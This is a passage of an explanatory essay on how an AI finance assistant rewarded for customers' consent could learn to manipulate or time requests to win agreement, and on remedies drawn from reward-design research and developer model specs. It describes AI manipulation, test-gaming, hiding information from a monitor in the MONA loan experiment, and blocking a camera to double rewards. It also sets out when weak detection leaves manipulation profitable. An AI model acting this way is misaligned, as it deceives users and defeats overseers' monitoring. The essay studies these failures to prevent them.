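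Each reward works by itself, but together they lead the robot to give everyone a wristband, because it earns points for respecting permissions that it hands out itself. Half the guests are adults, the robot can guess correctly from a guest's looks whether they are an adult two times in three, and humans check 1% of guests. The robot earns about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

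One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies is a *corrective reward*, given when the robot moves from the door to the bar. It equals what the robot could still have earned under the door reward, minus what it now expects to earn at the bar. Extra wristbands therefore don't benefit the robot while it is at the door, and it serves drinks normally afterwards. Alice could likewise score the assistant's request only on how well it explains the plan, and cancel the value of a yes when the answer arrives.

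But the door reward works because a guest's ID proves the guest's age, and Alice has no comparable document showing whether the woman understood the plan. The correction is also fragile. Deleting it would not change the system's expected reward, so the system has no reason to preserve it.

### Scoring the answer she would have given

Alice can instead keep the bonus and penalty and change which answer they depend on. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for any part of the world that they call *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's preferences are a typical case. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by its effect on the reward through every route except the delicate one. If $Z$ is the delicate part, the score of action $a$ is

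$$U(a,\; Z_{\bar a})$$

the reward the system would get if it took action $a$ while $Z$ developed as it would have done under a default action $\bar a$.

In their simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score for the short way assumes that the person is still on the path.

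In the consent case, the delicate part is the woman's attitude, and with it her answer. In the earlier example, the plain request earned 5 points on average and the slanted one 8. If Alice scores both by the answer to the plain request, both earn 5, and slanting the request gains the assistant nothing. The 10 points for the reorganization must also depend on this baseline answer. Otherwise the assistant would still need a real yes to earn them, and influencing the woman's answer could still increase its reward.

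The result depends heavily on the default. For a recommender, the obvious default is to do nothing, but a woman whom nobody asks gives no answer. Alice therefore has to specify a default request, such as a fixed script that a system reads out on the first Monday of the month. Alice's choice of wording and day then partly determines how the woman "would have" answered. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how the delicate part, here the woman's attitude, would have developed. Alice could simulate it under the default policy, assume a simple rule for how it changes over time, or hold it fixed at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled, but it needs a good model of the whole system. Holding the attitude fixed requires the least knowledge but works only if attitudes change little by themselves.

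Everitt and colleagues proposed a corrected design for recommenders, in which the designer rewards the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences instead of actual clicks. They stress that these predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts. Alice needs a stricter rule. Her model must predict the woman's answer to the plan, because if it predicts her answer to the assistant's message, a slanted message will skew the prediction too.

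#### What the baseline leaves out

The most serious drawback is that the woman's real answer no longer affects the assistant's score. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a similar design for the wristband robot. It scores each drink by whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. They warn that this approach is no use if people are supposed to control the system through the actual event, and consent is meant to provide that control. If the baseline answer is yes but the woman says no, the assistant still scores well by moving the money. Alice therefore needs a separate ban on acting against the woman's real answer, with the baseline used only for scoring.

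The assistant doesn't gain anything by explaining honestly either. Suppose again that the full explanation raises the chance of a yes from 0.4 to 0.6. The assistant still scores 4 points, minus 1 for giving the explanation. Alice could put the full explanation into the default script, which would raise the score to 6, but the assistant would get the 6 points even if it explained nothing.

A path-specific objective might help, because it can exclude some routes of influence and keep others. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they assume a recommender may build loyalty through good service. Alice could similarly exclude the woman's mood and keep her understanding of the plan, so that the assistant would earn points for explaining clearly but not for timing its explanations to suit her mood. However, the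 assistant would still benefit from choosing a quick review over a thorough one, because that choice works entirely through what she correctly understands. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

Any of these cuts needs a causal model of the woman. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot, in general, identify effects of this kind beyond a single time step. Alice would have to see how a message affected the accounts while the woman's attitude developed as if she had never read it. Alice can only calculate this from a simulation or from further assumptions. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw a causal influence diagram of their own task and refine it as they work. Such a diagram could supply the graph for the causal model, but if Alice computed the reward from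 the assistant's own diagram, the assistant could raise its score by leaving out an arrow.

Alice could avoid some of the modeling by actually asking a few people. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods makes the wristband robot behave as if a human will check every guest, although humans check only 1%. The method keeps the reward constant for all unchecked guests, so the robot's choices affect its reward only when someone checks. Alice could send an independent adviser to one customer in a hundred, chosen at random, to explain the plan from scratch and ask again. Only the answers given to the adviser would affect the reward. The assistant would gain nothing from any slant that the adviser corrects, provided it could not affect whom the adviser visits.

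Having an adviser ask for the woman's consent would work better against a slanted message than against a year of the assistant showing her inflation figures. Although the robot cannot change a guest's age, the assistant can change the woman's views before the adviser arrives, and she will then say yes to the adviser too.

#### Influence without an incentive

An assistant with a perfect path-specific objective can still change people. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user, whose interest in a topic grew whenever the system showed it to them. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it, and the researchers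 know of no general way to prove this.

A system may also take advantage of changes it did not aim for. When the ice-cream agent sometimes acted at random, it occasionally pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. The authors think this flexibility is often desirable. It is less welcome for consent, because if the assistant happens to unsettle the woman's view of cash while answering a question about inflation, a baseline that starts from her present attitude will include the change from then on.

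### Learning an answer the assistant cannot rig

Another approach treats consent as something the system learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever one the parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 points to a child with a banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child with a doctor's.

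The example also applies to the two sisters who share a savings account. Suppose the assistant asks one of them whether to move the money. If she says yes, its reward becomes 10 points for moving the money, and if she says no, it becomes 1 point for leaving the money alone.

Now suppose the older sister always says yes, the younger always says no, and the assistant knows this. It chooses its reward by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent will end up with does not depend on its policy:

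$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

where $e(h)$ is the average of the reward functions that the agent might learn from history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The condition has to hold from every point in the history, not only from the start. If each sister is equally likely to say yes or no, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the assistant has an even chance of either reward whichever sister it asks.

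A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. The answer then only reveals a fact that was settled before the agent did anything. In symbols,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ is a possible environment, including the relevant facts about the people in it. The history affects what the agent believes about the environment, and the environment alone determines the reward. This holds if the sisters always agree with each other, since asking either one just tells the assistant what both of them think.

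Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average learned reward, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes lead to the same optimal behavior.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its own side loses. Whether or not it swaps, it has an equal chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, Alice could prevent the assistant from changing the overall rate of agreement from 50%, and still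 find that the wrong half of her customers had agreed.

Now suppose the assistant loses 1 point for asking the older sister. Asking her is then 1 point worse than asking the younger one under both possible rewards. The assistant asks her anyway, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1. By the paper's Theorem 7, a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward in this way, with certainty and under every reward function the agent might learn.

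Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents to play the child in a small grid, where the child could walk to either parent, a pile of money or a stethoscope. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to ask the mother, even though it already knew her answer, and then went back for the money.

When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. Until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two rewards, so it went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 points under that mixture but -0.1 under the reward its parents would have named. An assistant with partial permission to act before anyone has answered would have the same reason to avoid asking whenever it expected a no. Alice can prevent this by treating a missing answer as a refusal.

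#### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any such process uninfluenceable. An agent that must maximize the reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it must instead maximize the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the grid experiment, the corrected agents treated the mother's answer as the right one, whether or not they had asked her.

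For the sisters, this simply means deciding in advance whose answer counts, which Alice can easily do. For a single woman, it means scoring the assistant by how she would have answered a default request, and that leads back to the baseline and its costs. (Farquhar and colleagues show that their path-specific objectives include this method as a special case.)

Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Yet people must be able to give and withdraw consent as they go along. An uninfluenceable process treats the woman's answer as evidence of a fact that was already true, whereas on Renzo's account her consent is a decision, which she may make differently tomorrow. It is hard to see how Alice could have a signal that the assistant cannot affect but that the woman can change after talking to the assistant.

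A signal left open to influence may stop carrying any information. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and its choice does not depend on what they want, then nobody can learn anything about their preferences from their behavior. An assistant that can get a yes from every customer will produce the same log whether the customers want the plan or not. Ward adds that the same loss occurs even without manipulation if the observer can't tell whether it has happened.

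As a remedy, Ward suggests that a system assume people have similar values, so that it can learn what others want from one person's uninfluenced choices. An assistant that was unsure whether its plan suited people would then have a reason to observe the woman's answer without influencing it. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this works only until the system has learned what it needs to know, after which it starts to manipulate people. Ward agreed that this was a problem.

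### Approval before the outcome

The remaining design changes how far ahead the training looks. A myopic assistant has no reason to spend a year changing the woman's mind, but it also has no reason to do anything useful that takes time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the useful planning and remove the incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action only by

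$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgment on what the action actually led to. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

The MONA paper uses Everitt's graphs to show that, at each step, ordinary reinforcement learning creates an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the incentive covers only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval.

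In one MONA experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a separate set of good tests. This experiment is the most similar to the consent case, because the model can shape the tests later used to judge it, as the assistant can shape the woman who will later answer.

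In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model, unlike the MONA model, learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor seems to have mattered little, because when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, the ordinary model still hid the nationality instead of stating it.

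A third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera and then collect its reward twice. Longer planning horizons made the agent more likely to do this, and a fully myopic agent didn't do it.

These tasks are small and artificial, and none involves a person's consent. But they show that the same reward can produce quite different behavior when training stops giving credit for later steps.

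#### Where the step ends

Whether MONA helps Alice depends on where she ends one step and begins the next. If the assistant's message is one step and the woman's answer arrives in the next, training gives the message no credit for a yes. A reviewer at Alice's company could read the message before it goes out and score it for fairness and completeness. If a step covers the whole conversation, including the answer, a slanted request is rewarded immediately, and MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues say the method cannot solve problems that fit into a single step, such as sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe.

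The reviewer must also judge without looking at results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the approval score came from running the rest of the task with a frozen copy of the model. The trained model soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in ways that the frozen copy detected. If Alice's reviewer scored messages by trying them on a frozen model of the woman, the assistant would learn whatever wording got a yes from that model.

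Reviewers with more expertise don't necessarily prevent this. The paper considers using a prediction market to forecast how useful an action will be, and warns that traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high score without reporting a problem. Traders who forecast consent could likewise rate a slanted request highly because they correctly expect it to win consent.

MONA also gives up some performance. The assistant won't learn an unusual but excellent way to explain pensions unless the reviewer can see in advance why it is good. In early 2025, the MONA paper advised against using the method for the systems of the time, whose misbehavior developers could still mostly detect and correct. It presented the method as preparation for much more capable systems. The paper adds that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training, and a model might pursue long schemes for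 other reasons.

The assistant still has an incentive to win over the reviewer by writing messages that look fair. This is an improvement if the reviewer is harder to fool than the woman and has no savings at stake. But the reviewer sees one message at a time, and could reasonably approve each of the daily inflation figures that together change what the woman wants.

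## Consent as a limit on action instead of a good to promote

Most of the designs so far still include consent in a score that the assistant tries to raise, but change what the score depends on or how far ahead the assistant plans. Many moral philosophers would say that Alice made her mistake earlier, when she treated consent as a good to promote. On their view, the woman's consent limits what the assistant may do to her, and such a limit gives nobody a reason to seek more consent.

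If they are right, the problem comes from maximizing itself, and a better-written reward will not fix it. Otherwise, the problem is only that Alice wrote a crude reward.

### Promoting consent and honoring it

*Deontology*, a survey of moral theories that treat such limits as basic, illustrates them with a case in which you are about to kill two innocent people, and I can stop you only by killing one. If killing is only a bad outcome to minimize, I should kill the one. A constraint against killing forbids this. The constraint is *agent-relative* because it gives each person the aim of not killing anyone themselves. An aim that everyone shares, such as having as few killings as possible, is *agent-neutral*.

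Robert Nozick called a limit of this kind a *side constraint*. He contrasted it with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people try to minimize total rights violations. Philip Pettit distinguishes *honoring* a value from *promoting* it. Someone who promotes honesty may tell one lie to prevent five others, but someone who honors it does not lie even then.

Suppose the woman's brother and sister use a rival finance program that is about to move their savings without asking. She can block the program for all three of them through their shared family plan, and a slanted request from her assistant would get her to do it. An assistant that promotes respect for consent would send that request, because manufacturing her consent once prevents two violations of consent. One that honors consent would instead explain the danger fairly and accept her answer.

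Some consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, reply that autonomy does not support the constraint. They consider a case in which a trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. People often say that respect for autonomy forbids the push, because the man should decide what happens to his body. These consequentialists answer that the five on the track also have wishes about their bodies, and that pushing him lets five people live as they want instead of one. In their view, the man differs from the five in who causes which death, which is separate from the value of autonomy. They may still favor strong rights against interference, because such rights work well in practice.

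A consequentialist like this would not write Alice's bonus, because someone who wants people to live by their own choices does not care how often they approve $50 transfers. Such a consequentialist can also ignore outsiders' wishes. If the woman's bank and family want her to merge her pensions and she does not, only her wish counts toward what is better for her own life. If the assistant engineers her agreement, that counts against the plan, because the choice is less fully hers. Much of the incentive to manufacture consent therefore comes from counting agreements when Alice cared about autonomy.

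An AI rewarded for promoting autonomy can still violate it now to increase it later, even if the measure of autonomy improves. The assistant in the family case manipulates the woman even if it measures autonomy perfectly. It would, for example, frighten her into taking a finance course if that made her later decisions more her own.

Alice can accept the consequentialist's argument without making the assistant a consequentialist. *Deontology* describes rule consequentialism, in which people choose rules by their results and then follow those rules. This approach favors a fairly simple rule against killing the innocent, because exceptions for good ends would make the rule harder to follow and weaken people's reluctance to kill. Alice could likewise judge her designs by their results and still give the assistant a rule against manipulation, with no exception for preventing other manipulation.

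### A robot that acts only on informed consent

Alignment researchers have imagined a household robot that follows such a rule. It does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants something done and understands what doing it will involve. It needs no permission to stand in the living room, because she put it there. But it has to watch her to infer what she consents to, so its packaging prominently warns of this, and it may shut itself off if it infers that she does not understand the warnings. The instruction booklet recommends that she first give it permission to discuss what her commands mean, because otherwise it will often fail to act without explaining why.

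For this robot, talking is one of the acts that need consent. If the owner agrees to discuss chores, the robot still may not ask questions designed to extract as much as possible about her private life, however useful the answers would be. It also would not optimize a conversation to convince her of something. The robot's limit therefore covers the conversation in which it would win her consent, unlike Alice's ban, which covered only transfers and so left the assistant with a reward for winning consent.

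The robot cannot ask about every movement of its arm, so it has to infer some consent. If it knows that its owner takes cream in her coffee, it adds the cream. If she sends it out for bananas, she consents to the ordinary consequences of a shopping trip, but not to a route chosen because it will set off a chain of hurricanes and an economic crash. When more is at stake, the robot needs to be more confident that she consents, which in practice means asking her. Renzo would deny that an inference about someone's will is ever consent, as he did with the neighbor who props up the porch. His objection matters for a decision like a pension merger, though hardly for adding cream.

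A separate rule against violating people's autonomy protects them when an AI system has learned their values wrongly. One objection is that the rule is unnecessary, because a system that learns what people value will learn that they value autonomy if they do, and nobody should impose it on them if they don't. But suppose the finance assistant has missed the woman's fear of being out of work again, and so mistakenly estimates that talking her out of her attachment to cash would benefit her. The rule would still block most ways of doing this, whatever score the result gets, because manipulating what people want usually involves fooling them. It leaves a gap, though, because reading accurate inflation figures every morning could change what she wants without anyone fooling her.

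A harder objection to answer is that the robot must know what its owner believes to tell whether she is informed, and what she wants to tell whether she consents. Both are hard to infer because people are often irrational, which is also why values are hard to learn. Defenders reply that informed consent is probably simpler to learn than everything people care about, so a rough grasp of it could produce acceptable behavior, if not the best. That is plausible in the banana example, but in the merger example a robot with a rough grasp of consent would still have to distinguish understanding a plan from being in a good mood.

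The limit set by consent also can't be the only rule. A baby does not consent to having its diaper changed, and some acts affect so many people that the robot could never ask them all.

### When consent guides the other person

A ban on transfers gives the woman control over her savings. Healey (2022) argues in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that control is only part of what makes consent valuable. He rejects what he calls the Gate Opener Model, the view that consent mainly serves to let people control who may enter the areas of life that belong to them.

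His main example is Mary, who can raise a physical barrier whenever her husband, Ted, tries to have sex with her against her will. She can also decide whether his touch would wrong her. Her control is complete, yet something is badly wrong with a marriage in which she has to use the barrier, because her consent plays no part in how Ted decides what to do. In a milder case, Dan could lock away a book his mother gave him, but it still matters that his friend Carla asks before she borrows it.

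In Healey's *relational model*, people gain a valuable kind of relationship when one treats the other's consent as a "deliberative constraint" and both understand this. Carla must let Dan's answer govern what she does, both must believe that she does, and each must believe that the other believes it.

The bank's fingerprint lock is the woman's equivalent of Mary's barrier. It protects her money from an assistant that treats her refusal as something to get around. The lock is enough if Alice cares only about control, but if Healey is right, she also has to care about why the assistant leaves the money alone.

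Healey limits his claim mostly to friendships and sexual relationships, and says the model may suit arm's-length economic dealings less well. A finance program seems closer to those dealings, and software may not have the attitudes his model requires. But he does think a patient cares whether a surgeon she has just met lets her consent guide the operation. The woman has a similar, practical interest, because she need not wonder what the assistant will try next if it treats her refusal as final.

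Under the relational model, too, promoting a value can undermine it. Suppose Alice added points for shared understanding. Part of that understanding is the woman's belief that the assistant respects her consent, and the assistant could strengthen that belief with reassuring messages while still choosing the best day to ask.

### Writing the limit into a ranking

Consequentialists have a more technical reply, which is to *consequentialize* the constraint: to restate it as a ranking of histories, so that obeying it becomes choosing the best history available. For an agent $a$ deciding at time $t$, the ranking could be

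$$U_{a,t}(h) = V(h) - M\,m_{a,t}(h)$$

where $V(h)$ is everything else of value in the history, $m_{a,t}(h)$ is 1 if this agent manufactures consent at this time and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is larger than any possible difference in $V$. Every history in which the assistant manufactures consent now then ranks below every history in which it does not.

Both subscripts are necessary. In the family case, one slanted request stops a rival program from committing two violations. In a second case, the assistant's next software update will make it pushier, and it will manipulate the woman twice next month unless a slanted request today gets her to turn off updates. In the table, unauthorized transfers and manipulation both count as violations of consent.

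| Violations that the ranking counts | Slant now to stop two by the rival? | Slant now to stop two of its own later? |
|---|---|---|
| By anyone, at any time | Yes | Yes |
| By this assistant, at any time | No | Yes |
| By this assistant, now | No | No |

Only the last row matches a strict side constraint. If Alice uses ordinary reinforcement learning and penalizes the assistant for each manipulation, she gets the middle row, because the assistant adds up its expected penalties over the whole planning period and will accept one today to avoid two next month. To get the last row, she would have to train the assistant to consider only the current step's penalty, or remove manipulative messages from its options at every step.

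So a ranking can express much of what defenders of constraints want, but it can't reproduce a rule under which every available option is wrong, because at least one of a finite number of options always ranks highest. Suppose that every wording of a request steers the woman, and that staying silent steers her too. A strict moralist may say that the assistant acts wrongly whatever it does. Under a ranking, the least bad option counts as right. Alice can accept this, since the assistant has to do something.

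Rules that depend on what else was possible are harder to express as a ranking of outcomes. The woman in the earlier example would gladly clear her card debt, but she is offered the payment only together with a pension merger. Alice might allow the assistant to offer the pair when the bank sells nothing else, and forbid it when the debt payment is available alone. Suppose the assistant gets 10 points for offering the pair, 0 for making no offer, and loses 1 point for offering the debt payment alone. If it follows the rule and otherwise maximizes points, it offers the pair when the bank sells nothing else and makes no offer when the debt payment is available alone. A ranking based only on what happened can't produce both choices, because it must put the pair either above no offer or below it. Alice can repair the ranking by adding to each history a record of the offers that were open. But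 then she has to know the rule before she can write the ranking, and she learns nothing new about consent from it.

A penalty "larger than any possible difference" is also difficult to apply under uncertainty. If every message has some small chance of being manipulative and silence has none, an assistant that gives manipulation absolute priority never speaks. A finite $M$ avoids this, but it also means that a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. With $M$ at 1,000, a 0.2% chance of manipulation subtracts 2 points from the expected score, more than the 1 point the assistant gained from a full explanation under the ban.

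Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, attacks explaining conduct by outcomes. He thinks this replaces reasons to act with reasons to bring it about that one acts, which he regards as different and distorted. He gives the example of tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them. An outcome-centered lawyer explains that the law sets prices to encourage socially useful conduct, and this explanation leaves out the idea that someone has done wrong.

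Alice could ignore the difference between the two descriptions if they always led to the same conduct. Hurley borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which a vicious gangster pays for his coffee out of self-interest, just as a virtuous customer pays for hers out of virtue. The gangster would presumably stop paying once he could leave without anyone noticing.

### A charge for manipulation

Manipulation is often hard to notice, so a charge for it can work only when somebody recognizes it. If manipulating the woman gains the assistant $g$ points and Alice's monitor recognizes it with probability $d$, the charge deters it only when

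$$M > \frac{g}{d}$$

In the earlier example with a ban, a slanted explanation gained 4 points over a plain request. If the monitor detects one slanted explanation in ten, the penalty must exceed 40 points to deter them. The required penalty also grows with the value of the reorganization. If the reorganization were worth 100 points instead of 10, the slanted explanation would gain 49, and the penalty would have to exceed 490.

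If Alice set an enormous penalty, it would also fall on honest messages, because the monitor will sometimes mistake them for manipulation. In the table, whose numbers are again invented, the monitor makes this mistake with one full explanation in fifty and recognizes the choice of a favorable day only one time in a hundred.

| Message | Gain over a plain request | Chance of a charge | Net gain, charge of 45 | Net gain, charge of 310 |
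|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full explanation | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −5.2 |
| Slanted explanation | 4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −27 |
| Request on a favorable day | 3 | 0.01 | 2.55 | −0.1 |

A charge of 45 stops the slanted explanation and leaves the full one barely worthwhile, but the assistant then does best by waiting for a favorable day. A charge of 310 stops the waiting too, but any charge above 50 makes the full explanation a loss, so the assistant explains nothing beyond the plain request. Deterring the least visible method therefore deprives the woman of the explanation she needs, unless Alice can improve the monitor.

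The earlier test for valid consent could at worst reduce the assistant's reward to zero. A penalty can take away more than the assistant would have gained, so it deters even methods that the monitor recognizes only occasionally.

A true limit on action holds however high the stakes are, because no reward can outweigh it. But if Alice enforces the limit with a filter that blocks manipulative messages, the filter has to recognize them. If it catches only one slanted wording in ten, the assistant can still use the other nine, and it loses nothing by trying a wording that gets blocked.

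The limit would depend less on detecting violations if it applied to the search for a message. Alice could keep predictions of the woman's answer out of the process that chooses the message's wording and day. The assistant would then choose the explanation she was likely to understand best. This comes closer to Healey's deliberative constraint than any penalty does. But it requires a measure of understanding, and some wordings that score well on it may win agreement for other reasons.

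### Facts that a log cannot record

Even an honest monitor with a complete log would miss some manufactured consent. Suppose two customers receive the same request on the day their employers announce record profits. Both understand the plan and say yes. The first would have agreed on any day, but the second agreed only because the assistant asked on that day. Their logs are identical, so a reward that depends on the recorded history must give them the same score.

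These are *modal* facts, or facts about what would or could have happened. Renzo's requirement depends on another one, whether the assistant would have held back if the customer had said no. If a customer always agrees, the log is the same whether or not the assistant would have held back. Path-specific objectives can only estimate such facts, and the estimate comes from something other than what actually happened.

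Alice can learn something about how customers would have responded to a different request by comparing groups of them. Suppose she randomly assigns 100 customers to a plain request and 100 to a slanted one, and 50 agree in the first group and 80 in the second. If the groups are otherwise alike, about 30 of the 80 agreed only because of the slant. She cannot tell which 30, so she has no basis for penalizing the assistant for any particular yes. She could judge the assistant's policy as a whole, but she could not tell from the comparison whether the influence was honest, since a full explanation can raise agreement too.

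Philosophers who want consent to be practical have a reason not to make it depend on mental states that others can't observe. Healey discusses Renée Bolinger, who holds that consent helps people manage the risk of wronging one another. In her example, a patient, Arnold, asks a surgeon, Beth, for an optional operation. If Beth's permission depended on Arnold's settled desires, which she can't observe, she might refuse to operate for fear of violating his rights. A publicly recognized act of consent removes that fear, so Bolinger concludes that such an act is generally enough, whatever the person giving it intends. The argument is persuasive for a surgeon who can't predict when Arnold will sign, but if his signature alone is enough, an assistant that can predict this can manufacture consent more easily.

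### What developers have written down

Developers of large AI models have begun to publish rules that resemble side constraints. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company intends for its Claude models, defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass rational agency. It also rules out deceptive framing, selective emphasis, and persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses. The slanted request clearly breaks these rules, but the request made on a favorable day may not, since a good mood is not obviously a weakness.

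Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs in someone that they have not consented to and *would not* consent to if they understood what was happening. A model has to judge what the person would consent to from its own understanding of them, because no transcript contains the answer.

The company also lists seven *hard constraints*, which no instruction or argument can override. They cover, for example, weapons capable of mass casualties and undermining human oversight of AI. Anthropic writes that honesty, which it takes to include not manipulating people, is not a hard constraint but should work as "something quite similar to one".

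Anthropic explicitly distinguishes honoring a constraint from promoting a goal. The hard constraints restrict what Claude itself does and "are not broader goals that Claude should otherwise promote". Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, but the constraint does not require it to prevent such attacks, and Claude may not undermine appropriate human oversight to stop one. This has the same structure as refusing to kill one person to save two. Anthropic admits that the implication is unattractive but accepts it for the sake of predictability. Claude can always satisfy every hard constraint by refusing to act, so the constraints never rule out all of its options at once.

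Anthropic's honesty rules similarly apply to Claude's own assertions and do not require it to increase honesty in the world. A model that followed them would not slant a request to the woman, even to protect her brother and sister. Anthropic does want Claude to promote some things, such as independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It described its highest-level rules as mostly prohibitions and told models to default to inaction when two of those rules conflict. On 29 October 2026, it reorganized the document around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version adds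 principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act.

Those principles sound more like goods to promote, and a model could take them too far by deciding what a person would choose if she understood more. OpenAI addresses this in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has already made. By the same rule, the finance assistant may not log this year's approval based on last year's.

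The new version also contains rules for inferred preferences. Infobae describes a model that helps someone compare job offers. The model may assume she still wants predictable hours, which she once mentioned, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it. In an example that thezvi reproduces, a user asks for chicken pad Thai, and the model finds a mention of a severe peanut allergy in an old order confirmation. The model should ask whether to add an allergy note to the new order. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to ignore the allergy or to add the note without asking, whereas the household robot would add the cream.

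If a user has asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, OpenAI lets her override that request later, but only by expressly cancelling it. If she only asks for lava cake, the model checks with her first. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly. OpenAI's choice makes it harder for an assistant to gain from an old agreement, since the user can always withdraw it.

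OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also mentions a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This would remove some reasons to seek consent, but the finance assistant would still have one, because it believes that the reorganization benefits the woman and it needs her consent to carry it out.

Both companies say that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. A written limit has to reach the model through training, which can turn it back into a penalty to be weighed against other rewards. If graders notice and mark down only one case of manipulation in ten, the model also learns from the nine that went unpenalized.

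## Evidence from AI systems trained on human approval

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts a consent term into an AI system's training reward and then examines how the system gets people to agree. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns users' ratings. A good rating is not consent, because users rate a response after reading it and a bad rating doesn't stop the system from doing anything. But training on ratings, like Alice's consent term, rewards a favorable human reaction that the system can influence.

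An assistant will learn to manufacture consent only if it can change people's answers, changing them raises its reward, and it discovers this during training. No existing study shows that all three conditions hold for consent, but several provide evidence about some of them.

### Rewards that resemble a consent term

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains agents to use no more access to a computer than their task requires. Its reward includes a term for "correct escalation", with a weight of 0.10, and a penalty for attempting forbidden actions, with a weight of 0.75. Escalating usually means referring a decision to a higher authority, which need not be a person. The escalation reward seems to depend on whether the agent refers the right decisions, whatever the answer, so it gives the agent little reason to influence that answer.

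*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a score for assistants that offer help without waiting for a request. The score adds the benefit to the task and any long-term benefit that the user endorses, then subtracts penalties for interruptions, questions, mistakes and loss of privacy. The paper treats a user's acceptance of help as evidence to interpret and warns against automatically maximizing it. A penalty for each question would discourage the finance assistant from asking about $50 transfers, but it would not discourage the assistant from slanting the requests it still makes.

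Tab, a commercial model made by the code editor company Cursor, comes closer to Alice's design. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which is applied only if the programmer presses the Tab key. Cursor trains the model on which suggestions people accept and reject, so the training signal is agreement to an act before it happens, though much less is at stake than in a pension merger.

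Cursor reports that a version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01. So the model probably raised the rate by withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected, not by persuading them to accept more. That is mostly good in a code editor, but an assistant with the same reward might stop mentioning the pension merger.

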